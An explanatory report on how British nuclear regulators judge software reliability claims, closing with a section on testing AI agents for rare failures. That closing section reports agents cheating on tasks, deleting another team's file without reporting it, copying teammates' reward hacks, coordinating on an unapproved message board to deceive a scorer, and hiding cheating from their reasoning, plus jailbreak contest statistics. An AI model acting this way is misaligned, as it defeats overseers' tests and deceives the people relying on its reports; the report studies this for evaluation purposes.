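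It also follows that finding 18 faults should lower confidence in the system, even after all 18 are repaired. When independent checks find many faults, ONR treats the production process as suspect. The operator must re-examine that process thoroughly to establish whether similar mistakes occurred elsewhere, then repeat enough of the independent checks to show that the corrected system meets its safety requirements.

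Less important systems need less evidence. Guerra and Sheridan, in *Justification of an FPGA-based System Performing a Category C Function*, describe a system that monitors vibration in the "gags", the plugs that throttle coolant gas flow through each of a reactor's 332 fuel channels. For a system in this lowest category, good commercial practice and quality certificates may support production excellence. The independent checks might include commissioning tests, data on prior use and the manufacturer's pedigree. Like the quality certificates, pedigree is evidence about the supplier, so the two legs overlap here.

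ONR's inspectors judge whether the evidence from the two legs is broad and rigorous enough for the pfd claimed. ONR provides no formula for calculating a pfd from that evidence. To claim 1 in 100, for instance, an operator might show that the supplier rigorously applied all the techniques for SIL 1 and a suitable selection of those for SIL 2. This approach assumes that better techniques produce a lower pfd.

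### Whether good practice predicts a low pfd

There is little direct evidence for that assumption. Korhonen and colleagues write only that people believe stricter development leads to more reliable products. Guerra and Sheridan point out that a well-structured development process is not direct evidence that a system behaves as required. Daniels and Tudor quote the committee behind the aviation standard DO-178C, which declined to give guidance on this same step from development to reliability. The committee was discussing methods that predict reliability from measurements of development, such as the rate at which developers detect defects.

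To test the link properly, researchers would need to know the pfds of many programs built in different ways, but nobody can measure the pfd of good protection software. Airliner software built to strict standards has an excellent record. However, no comparable fleet uses software built to loose standards, so researchers cannot tell from the record how much the strict standards contributed.

*Bayesian Belief Network Model Quantification Using Distribution-Based Node Probability* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2018) uses data from a handbook on American software projects, which lists how many defects different kinds of project produce and what share developers remove before delivery. Lee and colleagues used the top level of a well-known process maturity scale, combined with the Six Sigma quality programme, to represent high quality. The level below represented medium quality, and "spiral" development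 represented low quality. This ranking is questionable because spiral development means working in repeated cycles, which people can do well or badly. Lee and colleagues also had to count each category as one observation because they did not know how many projects the figures came from.

Even good defect data would not give a pfd, because faults differ widely in how often they cause failures. Good practice is a reason to expect a lower pfd, but the published evidence does not support any particular number.

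### When two legs are better than one

Bloomfield and Littlewood (2004), in *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims*, tried to work out how much a second leg adds. They split the doubt about a claim into two parts. Let p be the chance that a leg's assumptions are false, and α the chance that the claim is false even though the assumptions are true. If the claim is taken to be false whenever the assumptions are, then

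doubt = α(1 − p) + p

With both at 0.1, the doubt is 0.19, so the leg gives 81% confidence.

Now add a second leg, also based on tests and with the same figures. It is tempting to multiply the doubts, which gives 0.19 × 0.19 = 0.036, or about 96% confidence. This is correct only if the legs fail independently, in both their assumptions and their evidence. Bloomfield and Littlewood's cautious version gives no extra credit when both sets of assumptions are true. If r is the chance that both sets are false, the doubt is α(1 − r) + r:

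| Chance that both sets of assumptions are false | Confidence in the claim |
|---|---|
| 0.01 (as if independent) | 89.1% |
| 0.05 | 85.5% |
| 0.10 (always false together) | 81% |

In the last row, the second leg adds nothing.

Two legs of different kinds can give higher confidence. Suppose one leg is a proof that the software has no faults. The proof is certain if the specification is right, but the specification has a 10% chance of being wrong, so the proof alone gives 90% confidence. Adding the test leg raises this to 98.1% if the two legs' assumptions are independent, because tests can still support the claim when the specification is wrong. But if the test assumptions are also false in half of the cases where the specification is wrong, the same formula gives 94.5%, and if they are false in all of them, confidence stays at 90%.

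The specification is the most obvious link between proof and testing. If testers build the oracle from the same document that the analysts used for the proof, neither the proof nor the tests will reveal a requirement missing from it. Bloomfield and Littlewood also describe a more general link. Engineers who found that their tests misrepresented the plant would have reason to wonder whether they had misunderstood other things, including the requirements behind the proof.

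Operators can try to choose legs with different weaknesses. Bloomfield and Littlewood think this may be easier than designing two programs that fail on different demands, because people may understand the weaknesses of arguments better than those of programs. But each leg would then have to rely on weaker assumptions, so it would probably need more evidence. They also cite research which found that physicists were overconfident for more than a century about the accuracy of measured constants such as the speed of light, even though many separate groups worked on them.

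Results from one leg can also affect the other directly. If testing produces even one failure of a kind that the proof was supposed to rule out, confidence in the proof falls to zero. The test leg can still support the reliability claim if the program then passes enough further tests.

### How good news can lower confidence

In *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, Littlewood and Wright (2007) studied proof and testing together in more detail. Their model has six variables: the pfd, whether the specification is correct, whether the oracle is correct, the result of checking the program against the specification, the test result, and whether the assessor accepts the claim that the pfd is below 1 in 1,000. They assume pessimistically that any program passes a check against a wrong specification, and that a wrong oracle never reports a failure.

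In one example, the specification and the oracle are each 80% likely to be correct, and there is a 10% chance that both are wrong. If they were independent, that chance would be 4%. The doubt about the claim is 0.12 after a successful check against the specification and 0.074 after 4,602 tests without a failure. With both results, the doubt is 0.062, only slightly lower than with the tests alone, whereas multiplying the two doubts would have given 0.009.

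Their most favourable example looks much better. Each leg alone leaves a doubt of 0.12, and the two together leave 0.045. But although the paper describes the link between the specification and the oracle as positive, the chance that both are wrong is 10% in this example, lower than the 17.5% it would be if they were independent. With a positive link of the same size, the paper's formula gives a combined doubt of about 0.09, so the second leg removes roughly a quarter of the doubt instead of nearly two-thirds.

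Littlewood and Wright also found sets of beliefs for which a second favourable result makes the assessor less confident:

| Evidence | Confidence that the pfd is below 1 in 1,000 | Chance that the specification is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.0% | 0.03% |
| Successful check against the specification | 96.6% | 3.9% |
| 10,006 tests without a failure | 99.96% | 0.04% |
| Both | 96.7% | 3.7% |

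Adding the successful check to the tests increases the doubt from 0.04% to 3.3% because this assessor did not expect the program to pass. The assessor gave it only about a 1% chance of having no faults, and thought that a faulty program would almost never pass a check against a correct specification. In this model every program passes a check against a wrong specification, so a wrong specification would explain the success. The assessor also believed that if the specification was wrong, the program was probably very unreliable and the oracle was almost certainly wrong too, in which case the 10,006 passed tests are no evidence of reliability.

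Tests alone can have the same effect. With another set of beliefs, 17,921 passes lower confidence from 99.6% to 66.8%, because such a long run of successes suggests that the oracle cannot detect failures. Testers could guard against this by planting known faults in a copy of the program and checking that the oracle reports them.

Littlewood and Wright acknowledge that some of these beliefs are strange, and they leave open whether real experts hold anything like them. Their assumption that a wrong specification lets every program through also makes the effect larger. They found no case in which adding failure-free tests to a successful check lowered confidence, and they proved that this cannot happen when the claim is that the system never fails. Even without such strange beliefs, a broken check is one possible explanation for a result that is better than anyone had reason to expect.

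### A network with three nodes

Littlewood and Wright's model is a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked uncertain quantities with a table of probabilities for each. A smaller invented network shows how the calculation works. Process quality affects the pfd, and the pfd affects the test result. An assessor thinks there is a 70% chance that the supplier's process was good and a 30% chance that it was poor, and fills in this table:

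| pfd | Chance if the process was good | Chance if the process was poor | Chance of passing 1,000 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 60% | 10% | 90.5% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 35% | 40% | 36.8% |
| 1 in 100 | 5% | 50% | 0.004% |

Before any tests, the chance that the pfd is 1 in 10,000 is 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 45%. The other two values have chances of 36.5% and 18.5%, and the average pfd is about 1 in 440.

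Suppose the program passes all 1,000 tests. The assessor multiplies the prior chance of each pfd by the chance of passing all the tests at that pfd, which gives 0.407, 0.134 and almost nothing, then divides each result by the total, 0.541. The chance that the pfd is 1 in 10,000 is now 75%, and the average pfd is about 1 in 3,100. The network also uses the test result to update the chance that the process was good, which rises from 70% to 87%. If the program had failed at least once, that chance would have dropped to 50% and the average pfd would have worsened to 1 in 220. ONR's rule about independent checks that find many faults follows the same logic.

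The assessor can also see how much the judgement about the process matters. Before testing, an assessor certain that the process was good would get an average pfd of 1 in 1,100, and one certain that it was poor would get 1 in 185. After 1,000 passes, they would get 1 in 3,700 and 1 in 1,500, so the tests more than halve the ratio between the two figures. But no number of tests could bring the average below 1 in 10,000, because the table has no row for a lower pfd. An assessor who added such a row would get a different result from the same evidence.

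Real networks need far larger tables. If a quantity depends on five others, each with three levels, someone must supply probabilities for 243 combinations. Littlewood, Strigini and colleagues (1998), in *Examination of Bayesian Belief Network for Safety Assessment of Nuclear Computer-based Systems*, had this difficulty when they needed a large table for the performance of the design process.

### Networks and related methods for nuclear software

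Korhonen and colleagues quote a Finnish requirement that a reactor shutdown fail less than once in 100,000 demands "with a good confidence". Showing this by testing alone at 99% confidence would take about 460,000 tests without a failure, so they recommend Bayesian models that combine test results with expert opinion and evidence about how the software was developed.

The most detailed published network came from an American and Korean team working for the NRC. Chu, Varuttamaseni and colleagues (2018), in *Developing a Bayesian Belief Network Model*, divide development into five phases: requirements, design, implementation, testing, and installation and checkout. In each phase, the quality of the work affects how many defects people introduce, and the quality of the checks affects how many they remove. For example, if a phase inherits four defects and introduces ten, and its checks catch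 half of the inherited ones and 80% of the new ones, it passes four defects to the next phase.

The team questioned experts in three rounds. In the first two, specialists in general software quality helped build the network and fill in its tables. In the third, people who knew how two trial systems had been developed supplied the inputs. One system was the Idaho loop control system, which later went through 10,000 simulated demands, and the other was a prototype protection system from the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute.

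The experts disagreed widely about some of the numbers. Lee and colleagues, who include members of the same team, give an example from the requirements phase. One expert's middle estimate was that medium-quality checks would catch 68% of new defects in a simple program, while another's was 87%. Two and a half times as many defects escape under the first estimate as under the second. Lee and colleagues fitted a single curve to the answers for each question, then updated some of the curves with the handbook data and defect reports from the two trial systems.

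For the Korean prototype, the network estimated 9.89 remaining defects, with a standard deviation of 13.19. When Lee and colleagues left out the two most divergent opinions on each of the main inputs, the estimate fell to 7.53 and the standard deviation to 7.92. The smaller standard deviation doesn't necessarily make the second estimate more accurate, because the excluded experts may have been right. Lee and colleagues describe the defect figures as a demonstration based on limited information.

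These are numbers of defects, but a plant risk model needs a pfd, and Bishop and Bloomfield's worst-case bound is one way to convert them. If the prototype went through 10,000 representative tests and engineers correctly repaired each fault as it appeared, 9.89 initial faults would give an expected pfd of at most about 1 in 2,700, and 7.53 would give 1 in 3,600. In this calculation, the experts' disagreement affects the pfd less than the number of tests does.

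The Idaho system is one of the few cases where researchers could compare a network's prediction with a large set of tests, though the comparison has limited power. At 99% confidence, 10,000 tests without a failure contradict a predicted pfd worse than about 1 in 2,200, but they cannot separate a correct prediction of 1 in 20,000 from a wrong one of 1 in a million.

Idaho National Laboratory developed another method, called BAHAMAS, for software that is still at an early stage and has few test results. It traces software faults to human errors during development and estimates how likely those errors are with methods designed for studying operators' mistakes. A network combines them into a probability that the software contains faults. According to *Quantitative Evaluation of Common Cause Failures in High Safety-significant Safety-related Digital Instrumentation* (2022), analysts then multiply:

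failure probability = φ × probability that the software contains faults

The factor φ comes from existing software of the same class. If that software fails ten times as often per fault as the new program would, the resulting estimate is ten times too high.

*An Integrated Risk Assessment Process of Safety-Related Digital I&C Systems* (2021) reports failure probabilities for a shutdown system with four divisions. The probability is 1.554 × 10⁻⁴ (about 1 in 6,400) for the software in one processor that compares readings with trip limits, and 8.494 × 10⁻⁶ (about 1 in 118,000) for a common-cause failure of these processors in all four divisions.

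The second figure is surprisingly low. If all four divisions run the same program on nearly the same readings, the common-cause figure should be close to 1 in 6,400, about 18 times higher than the one reported. A lower figure needs evidence that the programs or their inputs really differ. Idaho National Laboratory's *Redundancy guided System theoretic Hazard* (2024) considers BAHAMAS useful and flexible but says it needs more work on verification and measuring uncertainty.

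Nordic researchers and the reactor supplier AREVA took a different approach to the same problem. In *Quantification of reactor protection system software reliability*, Bäckström, Holmberg and colleagues (2014) estimate a failure probability for each module of application software, the part written for a particular plant's functions. They use the module's complexity and the quality of the checks on it as indirect evidence, and operating experience as direct evidence. Operating experience can correct a poor initial judgement, but it does so slowly when demands on the software are rare.

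### Explicit judgement or false precision

Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *Confidence*, argue that a proper assessment of risk needs a numerical measure of confidence in each claim. Regulators and operators already act on judgements of confidence, and a stated number can be challenged. In the American and Korean network, for example, if both experts had called the checks "medium quality", nobody would have noticed that they expected very different numbers of defects to escape. Analysts can also change one input at a time to see which disagreements matter and where another test or review would help most.

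The result can be mistaken for a measurement. BAHAMAS gives failure probabilities to four significant figures, but one of these probabilities changes by a factor of 18 under a different assumption about how the four divisions fail together. Littlewood and Wright deliberately kept their network small, much smaller than those used for nuclear software, and analysed it with algebra, yet its behaviour still surprised them. They warn against trusting the output of such networks naively, because an analyst who only enters numbers into a program may never notice a result like the one in which favourable evidence lowered confidence.

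Bloomfield and Rushby (2022) argue that no single measurement can capture confidence in a safety case. They want assessors to consider the case for the claim, the case against it and the doubts that remain. Bloomfield also co-wrote the 2007 paper, and the two positions are compatible if the number goes into the risk model and the reasons and doubts go to whoever decides whether to license the plant.

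ONR's guidance is similar. ONR expects estimates of how much software faults contribute to a system's unreliability to be based on a qualitative evaluation. It also expects operators who use models to calculate failure probabilities for computer-based systems to justify the method and account for uncertainty in the inputs. For a Bayesian network, that means showing how the most doubtful entries in its tables affect the result. For example, an operator who entered 1 in 118,000 in a risk model should also report the plant's risk with 1 in 6,400 instead.

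## Regulators' limits on the reliability that may be claimed

British regulators limit the reliability an operator may claim, however the operator combines the evidence. A claim that software fails on about three demands in ten needs no special argument, though ordinary development standards still apply. ONR expects the full two-leg procedure for any better claim. The lowest probability of failure on demand (pfd) it considers justifiable for any single computer-based system is 1 in 10,000.

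ONR set the threshold at 0.3, although engineers usually work in factors of ten, so that claims of around 1 in 10 would fall clearly inside the procedure. If the threshold were exactly 0.1, an operator could avoid the procedure by claiming 0.11. The Atomic Weapons Establishment, which makes Britain's nuclear warheads, allows a claim no better than 0.3 failures a year for unjustified software, according to the ATLAS Consortium, the consultants who reviewed 52 documents on software reliability for ONR.

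Between the two thresholds, the limit depends on the system's safety class. ONR would initially accept a claim of 1 in 10 for a class 3 system built to SIL 1 of IEC 61508, 1 in 100 for a class 2 system built to SIL 2, and 1 in 10,000 for a class 1 system, such as the main means of tripping a reactor, built to SIL 4. Each figure is the weakest in that level's range. To claim the better value of 1 in 100 for class 3 or 1 in 1,000 for class 2, an operator needs a hardware analysis that meets it and a correspondingly stronger case for the software. The limit for class 1 stays at 1 in 10,000. Under these limits, the 1 in 1,000 claimed for Sizewell B's primary system is the most that could be claimed for a class 2 system today.

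### Small credits and second systems

Several weak claims can combine into a strong one. Suppose a plant fault would happen once a year if nothing intervened, and four ordinary control systems could each prevent it. If an analyst credits each system with a pfd of 0.3, the calculated frequency falls to 0.3⁴ per year, or about once in 123 years. The analyst has then claimed more for the four systems together than ONR allows for a class 3 system that has been through the full procedure, even though none of the four has been through it.

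This credit is easy to miss because it is already included in the figure for how often the plant will need its protection system. If it is missed, the protection system may be given a lower class than it should have. The four control systems may also share a software fault, which could invalidate all the credit at once. ONR therefore wants the total credit for such systems in any one sequence of events to be no better than about 1 in 10. If an operator needs more credit, inspectors should consider whether to treat the control systems as safety systems and require a full justification.

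A plant that needs a pfd below 1 in 10,000 must have a second protection system, and ONR expects this to be simple hardware, as at Sizewell B. Despite much research, ONR regards it as an open question whether anyone can show that two complex computer-based systems fail independently. It may still accept such a pair as a special case. Each system must pass the two-leg procedure, and the operator must review the relevant science and past precedents, commission an independent assessment of everything that could make both systems fail together, and keep the case up to date as knowledge improves.

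### Where 1 in 10,000 came from

The limit does not seem to be based on how many tests a stronger claim would need, although the testing would take a long time. The Sizewell B rig would have needed about 160 days of failure-free tests to support a claim of 1 in 10,000, and more than four years to support 1 in 100,000. But in the 2008 edition of its guide, ONR treated statistical tests as something that would strengthen a claim, and did not give their number as a reason for the limit. A limit based on how much testing is practical would also have changed as computers became faster and cheaper, but this one has not.

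ONR itself reasons more from common-cause failure. Its *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2014) generally limits claims about common-cause failure to 1 in 100,000 at best, whatever the technology. ONR judges this to be the best figure that current data and methods can support for a simple system. A complex or novel system may need a weaker figure, such as 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 1,000. In its guide on computer-based systems, ONR calls 1 in 10,000 the "common cause cut-off limit" for a single system.

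For simple hardware, this judgement can be compared with records. In the Westinghouse protection systems that Eide and colleagues studied, common-cause failures contributed about 2 in 100,000 to the estimated pfd, slightly worse than ONR's limit. Nobody has comparable records for protection software, so the extra factor of ten is a judgement about complexity.

If one software system and one simple hardware system fail independently, the lowest probability of failure that can be claimed for them together is the product of the two limits, 1 in a billion. Littlewood and Strigini reported the same figure as the requirement for the EPR, which left no margin.

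The figure of 1 in 10,000 is older than the guides. Hunns and Wainwright, the two inspectors who set out the regulator's position during the Sizewell B assessment, used it in 1991. In 2008, ONR cited four public documents to support it: a 1992 report on tolerable risk by the Health and Safety Executive, a guide from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the standard IEC 61226, and the 1998 report of Littlewood's study group. By 2023, ONR had replaced the first two citations with a newer IAEA guide and the international regulators' common position.

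These sources are less independent than they look. The Health and Safety Executive was the nuclear inspectorate's parent body, both inspectors took part in the study group, and ONR is a member of the task force that wrote the common position. Their agreement shows that specialists find the figure reasonable, but it adds little evidence that the figure is right.

So the limit of 1 in 10,000 on common-cause failure is a judgement, sensibly rounded to a power of ten. ONR inspectors told the ATLAS Consortium that any estimate more precise than a factor of ten is likely to attract scrutiny, because there is no agreed way to assess software reliability accurately.

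### Limits and targets elsewhere

Other regulators share ONR's doubts about measuring software reliability, but not all of them cap the reliability that may be claimed. All members of the Regulator Task Force on Safety Critical Software agreed to require developers to state how reliable the software must be, while recognising that achieving this is "less demonstrable than other requirements". The 2026 revision of the task force's common positions adds that they remain applicable to artificial intelligence, including machine learning, as plants consider using it.

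ONR cites the common position and the IAEA's guide SSG-39 as public statements of what operators can justifiably claim. It also follows a Western European Nuclear Regulators' Association rule that a plant must have a diverse means of doing the same job as a computer-based protection system if nobody can demonstrate the system's integrity "with a high level of confidence". The rule contains no number, so an operator and a regulator could disagree about when it applies.

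In 1997, Korhonen and colleagues quoted a Finnish requirement that a reactor shutdown fail less than once in 100,000 demands. That is a target for the plant, whereas ONR's figure limits what an operator may claim for one system. If both rules applied, a single software-based system would never be enough, however good it was. Adding a second system with a pfd of 1 in 10 would make up the difference if the two failed independently.

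American regulators have taken part in the task force's meetings since 2009. The NRC publishes the common position as a technical reference but does not endorse it for regulatory use. It has also funded many studies of how to calculate software reliability. According to the ATLAS Consortium, one of these studies found no method with all the desirable characteristics and chose three for further work: reliability growth models, Bayesian networks and statistical testing.

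The two approaches can give very different numbers. Idaho National Laboratory's estimate of 1 in 118,000 for a common-cause software failure is about a twelfth of ONR's limit, so a British operator could use it only as a best estimate in a risk model, if at all.

### Cautious figures among best estimates

In practice, the limit causes most trouble in risk models. A PSA normally uses best estimates, but the ATLAS Consortium found that British operators often enter cautious, high-confidence figures for software. The software can then dominate the results simply because its figure is more pessimistic than the others.

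Suppose the hardware of a protection system has a best-estimate pfd of 1 in 50,000 and the analyst enters ONR's limit of 1 in 10,000 for the software. Software then accounts for 83% of the system's calculated failures, and any money for improvements will probably be spent on it. The consultants point out that the 46,052 failure-free tests needed to support 1 in 10,000 at 99% confidence also support about 1 in 66,000 at 50% confidence. Using that figure reduces the software's share to 43%, so hardware accounts for most of the calculated failures.

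The choice of best estimate also matters. The 50% figure is a median, but a model that adds up expected frequencies needs a mean. With a uniform prior, the same tests give a mean of about 1 in 46,000, and software again accounts for slightly more than half of the total. ONR's guides do not mention means, so the analyst must choose which to use.

Few programs have been through 46,000 tests. For those that haven't, ONR tells operators in its guide on PSA to estimate software reliability by methods that "meet industry accepted practices", but the consultants found no such practices. They didn't find a better approach in other industries either. The aviation industry leaves software out of its final risk figures and uses order-of-magnitude values only to explore how reliable the software would need to be.

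The consultants held workshops with industry and with ONR's inspectors in 2022, which produced several remedies. Operators now tend to enter cautious figures and relax them where they cause problems. Under one of the remedies, they could instead start with best estimates, then rerun the model with figures at 95% confidence to see how much the risk rises. The inspectors agreed that having both sets of figures would help, but acknowledged that nobody has a framework for deriving the best estimates. For now, many would come from judgement, supported by operating experience where it exists.

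The consultants also recommend splitting each system into its sensors, processors, software and actuators, as the French company EDF does in a "compact model" that analysts have applied to Hinkley Point C. Analysts can then use good data for the hardware and vary the software figures separately. They can also set the software failures to zero to see hardware weaknesses that would otherwise be hidden by the software failures.

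If analysts model hardware and software separately and give each a pfd of 1 in 1,000, the model adds them to give the system a pfd of 1 in 500, although ONR's control specialists would still treat the system as 1 in 1,000. Analysts therefore have to divide the system's overall figure among its parts.

The usual assumption is that a software failure disables all identical channels. Some workshop participants thought this too pessimistic, because single channels running shared software sometimes fail alone. The consultants would keep the assumption in most cases but allow a lower figure for some simple devices. Keeping it seems right for faults in the trip logic, which every channel shares.

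ONR's control and instrumentation inspectors supported better estimates but feared a "back door" through which weaker systems could enter the rest of the safety case, which depends on engineering rules and high-confidence claims. They were told that operators could use risk models to set reliability targets as before.

That reply only partly answers the worry. The consultants also suggest that an operator could move a system to a lower class if the plant's risk stays acceptable even with a much worse pfd for that system in the model. This is a fair test of one system, but the result depends on the figures for all the others. If those figures are optimistic, each system will look unimportant when it is tested.

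### The 2026 redraft

ONR is rewriting the principles on which its limit depends. ONR (2026) consulted on a draft from 27 July to 18 September and planned to publish the final version by the end of the year. The draft, *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities (2026 edition)* (2026), replaces ESS.27 with a shorter principle, EDS.21, which covers "programmable safety systems", a term that includes chips with configurable logic as well as ordinary computers.

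EDS.21 keeps the outline of the two-leg procedure, with deeper independent assessment for stronger claims, but does not mention any testing. The 2014 principles required a comprehensive testing programme and "highly recommended" statistical testing to demonstrate numerical reliability.

The draft also leaves inspectors without the 2014 text's limit of 1 in 100,000 for common-cause failure. Its new principle on the subject, EDS.5, does give a better explanation of why there is a limit, which is that the possibility of common-cause failure limits a system's reliability however many redundant channels it has. The draft also shortens the special-case procedure for systems without reliability data. Operators would have to examine the relevant evidence and its limitations, but the procedure would no longer explicitly call for precedents and third-party assessment.

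ONR says it wanted shorter, higher-level principles, separate from detailed guidance. It explains the new term for programmable systems but gives no reason for dropping statistical testing or the common-cause figure. Numbers remain elsewhere in the draft. For example, a power reactor's critical safety functions should normally need no human action for 30 minutes.

The draft would leave the limit of 1 in 10,000 in place, because that figure is in the separate guide on computer-based systems. But the guide justifies the limit by referring to principles that the new edition would replace, so ONR will have to revise the guide, which was already due for review in December 2026. If ONR moves the advice on testing and the common-cause figure into the revised guide, little will change for inspectors. If it leaves them out, precedent will be the only basis for the limit, and an operator who does not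 want to pay for statistical tests will find it easier to argue against them.

### Whether a fixed limit makes sense

The argument for a limit is that more testing does not reduce some doubts, especially about whether the specification and the oracle are right. A claim of 1 in 100,000 is justified only if the chance of a serious mistake in either is about 1 in 100,000 or less, and nobody has a track record that could show this. By that standard, even a limit of 1 in 10,000 is generous.

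ONR's approach may be too generous for class 1 systems. Lower-class systems start at a weak value, and a better one has to be justified, but a class 1 system that satisfies ONR's criteria can claim the limit of 1 in 10,000 from the start. An operator could come to treat that limit as the normal figure. Sizewell B's owner, however, claimed ten times less reliability than the regulator might have allowed.

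The main objection is that the limit is the same however simple the software is. ONR would accept a claim of 1 in 100,000 for a simple system without software, but it holds a few hundred lines of fully verified code to the same 1 in 10,000 as a program of 100,000 lines. Littlewood and Strigini made a similar complaint about fixed limits in general. In 2008 ONR was more flexible, at least on paper. It applied the limit to complex systems whose failure could cause very large releases of radioactive material and told inspectors to consider the better end of each SIL range in other cases, although it counted all software as complex.

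ONR has acknowledged since 2008 that advances in software engineering might one day justify a lower figure. It has not said what evidence would be enough, so an operator has little reason to pay for proof or extra testing that may earn no credit. Now that AI has made proofs about machine code much cheaper, ONR could reasonably set out what evidence would support a claim of 1 in 100,000 for a very small, fully proved system. Besides the proof, there would have to be strong evidence that the specification was right.

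For larger systems, the limit is useful because it replaces an untestable claim with one that engineers can check. Suppose a plant fault occurs once in ten years and should lead to an unprotected event no more than once in 10 million years. A single system would need a pfd of 1 in a million, which takes 4.6 million failure-free tests to show at 99% confidence. Under ONR's limit, the operator has to add a second system, which must work in at least 99 of every 100 cases where the first one fails. If the second system is simple hardware that shares nothing with the first, about 460 failure-free tests and an argument for independence could support that claim.

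## Testing AI systems for rare failures

The 460 or so tests that could support a simple second system would take one rig less than two days at five minutes each. Developers of AI systems can run far more tests, so the number of runs is rarely the obstacle. If an AI agent (a model that works through a task in many steps, using software tools) needs five minutes per task, 1,000 copies can finish the 46,050 runs behind a claim of 1 in 10,000 in about four hours. But the formula for how many tests a claim needs holds only under certain conditions, which are much harder to arrange for an AI system than for a reactor trip.

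### What counts as a demand

The obvious choice of demand is one query for a chatbot and a whole task for an agent, from the starting files to the finished result.

The old argument over whether deterministic software can have a failure probability mostly doesn't apply to language models, because they usually generate text partly at random. The same query can produce a safe answer thousands of times and then a harmful one. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call the chance that a query produces a particular behaviour the query's elicitation probability. If that behaviour counts as a failure, the probability of failure on demand (pfd) is the average elicitation probability over the queries that users send. A given demand on protection software, from a given starting state, either always causes a failure or never does, whereas a very large number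 of queries to a language model may each carry a small chance of one.

An AI system's failures are harder to define than a protection system's failure to trip. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), counts an action as cheating if it is out of scope or against the rules and serves as a shortcut to the goal, whether or not the model meant to deceive. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes an agent whose task was to free up space in a shared file store. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using and did not report the deletion. This freed the space, so a script that measured only free space would have recorded a pass.

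The operational profile is a bigger problem. Nobody chooses which pipe breaks in a reactor, but some of a model's users choose inputs to make it fail. The security company Gray Swan runs public contests in which people try to get past models' safeguards. According to its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts on 26 models, and 2.8% of the attempts succeeded. The failure rate depends heavily on who is trying, since only 1,179 of those people had any success, and they averaged about 133 successes each.

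In the November 2026 contest, 0.3% of attempts against the most resistant model succeeded. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made 100 would have about a 26% chance of at least one success. Real attackers can do better, because they learn from each refusal and share what works. An average over last month's attacks is therefore a poor forecast of next month's, and anyone making a claim about hostile use should at least state how many attempts it covers and how skilled an attacker it assumes.

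### Runs that influence one another

Tests of AI agents are not independent if the agents share messages or files. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six models. Some agents rarely cheated when they worked alone, but 94% of those that saw a teammate's cheat accepted then cheated too. When an AI reviewer rejected the teammate's cheat, 34% still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

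Testers who run agents one at a time will miss this. If they run 46,050 agents in networks of 256, they have only about 180 independent trials, one per network. If they see no failures, they can claim with 99% confidence that fewer than about 1 network in 39 will contain a cheat.

Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, model a milder kind of dependence by adding a second unknown, λ, the chance that a run fails if the previous one failed. When failures cluster, long stretches without any are more likely, so a failure-free record is weaker evidence of reliability. In a long, steady sequence, the number of failure-free runs needed grows by a factor of about 1/(1 − λ). If λ is 0.5, the number needed rises from 46,050 to 92,100. If λ were 0.94, as high as the copying rate in Vaid's experiment, it would rise to about 770,000.

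### Who judges the runs

Unlike a test of a protection system, which produces a trip time, a test of an AI agent produces a transcript that may contain hundreds of actions. Nobody can read 46,050 transcripts carefully, so testers usually have another AI model read them first.

If a judge wrongly flags one good run in 1,000, it will raise about 46 false alarms over 46,050 runs, and people have to check each one. If the agent fails once in 10,000 runs, the flagged runs will also include about five real failures. A tired reviewer could easily dismiss one as a false alarm, much as the testers in Idaho attributed a missing trip to their own equipment. Without human review, even a perfect agent would appear to fail about once in 1,000 runs.

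If the judge misses a fifth of failures at random, the number of failure-free runs needed rises from 46,050 to about 57,600. This is a modest increase, provided the one-fifth figure is right. Testers can check that figure by planting known failures, but if a judge catches 80 out of 100, its true detection rate could be as low as 69%, at 99% confidence, which would raise the requirement to about 67,000 runs.

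Planted failures are also limited to tricks that somebody has thought of. AISI estimated how often its judge missed cheating by testing it on examples that people had found by hand, but those examples would not include any trick that both the people and the judge missed. AISI therefore presents its cheating rates as lower bounds, whereas a safety claim needs an upper bound. Staff at NIST, the American standards agency, confirmed each successful cheat that their tool detected, but NIST likewise warns that the tool may have missed some.

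Asking the agent about its cheating does not help much. In AISI's tests, models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time and often did not mention it in their written reasoning.

An agent can also interfere with the judging, which protection software cannot do. In July 2026, according to Faisal, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated during a cybersecurity test exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board, looking for ways to deceive the automatic scorer. These could not be counted as 1,200 independent runs, and the scorer was not a reliable oracle. Similarly, a model that can distinguish a test from real use could behave well in all 46,050 runs and differently afterwards.

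### How the measured rates compare

Gray Swan's tracker gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Its December 2026 results for 20 models range from 0.8% to 62.8%. They look like this beside the nuclear figures:

| Figure | Rate | Roughly |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, cheating | 62.8% | 5 in 8 |
| ONR's threshold for software claims that need no special argument | 30% | 3 in 10 |
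| Claude Fable 5.2, cheating | 4.1% | 1 in 24 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, cheating | 0.8% | 1 in 125 |
| Sizewell B primary protection system, claimed pfd | 0.1% | 1 in 1,000 |
| ONR's limit for one computer-based system | 0.01% | 1 in 10,000 |

The best agent's cheating rate is 80 times ONR's limit. The comparison is rough, because most cheating does far less harm than a reactor that fails to trip, and an agent doing a job is not a safety system. But it does show that ordinary testing is good enough for now to measure how often agents cheat. Failures this common turn up within a few hundred runs, so it doesn't take 46,050 runs to show that an agent falls short of 1 in 10,000.

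The numbers are imprecise. The interval for Claude Opus 5.5, which also scored 4.1%, runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. The average also gives each scenario equal weight, which no real user would do. If all of GPT-6.2 Astra's cheating came from one scenario, a customer whose work resembled that scenario would see cheating in 20% of runs.

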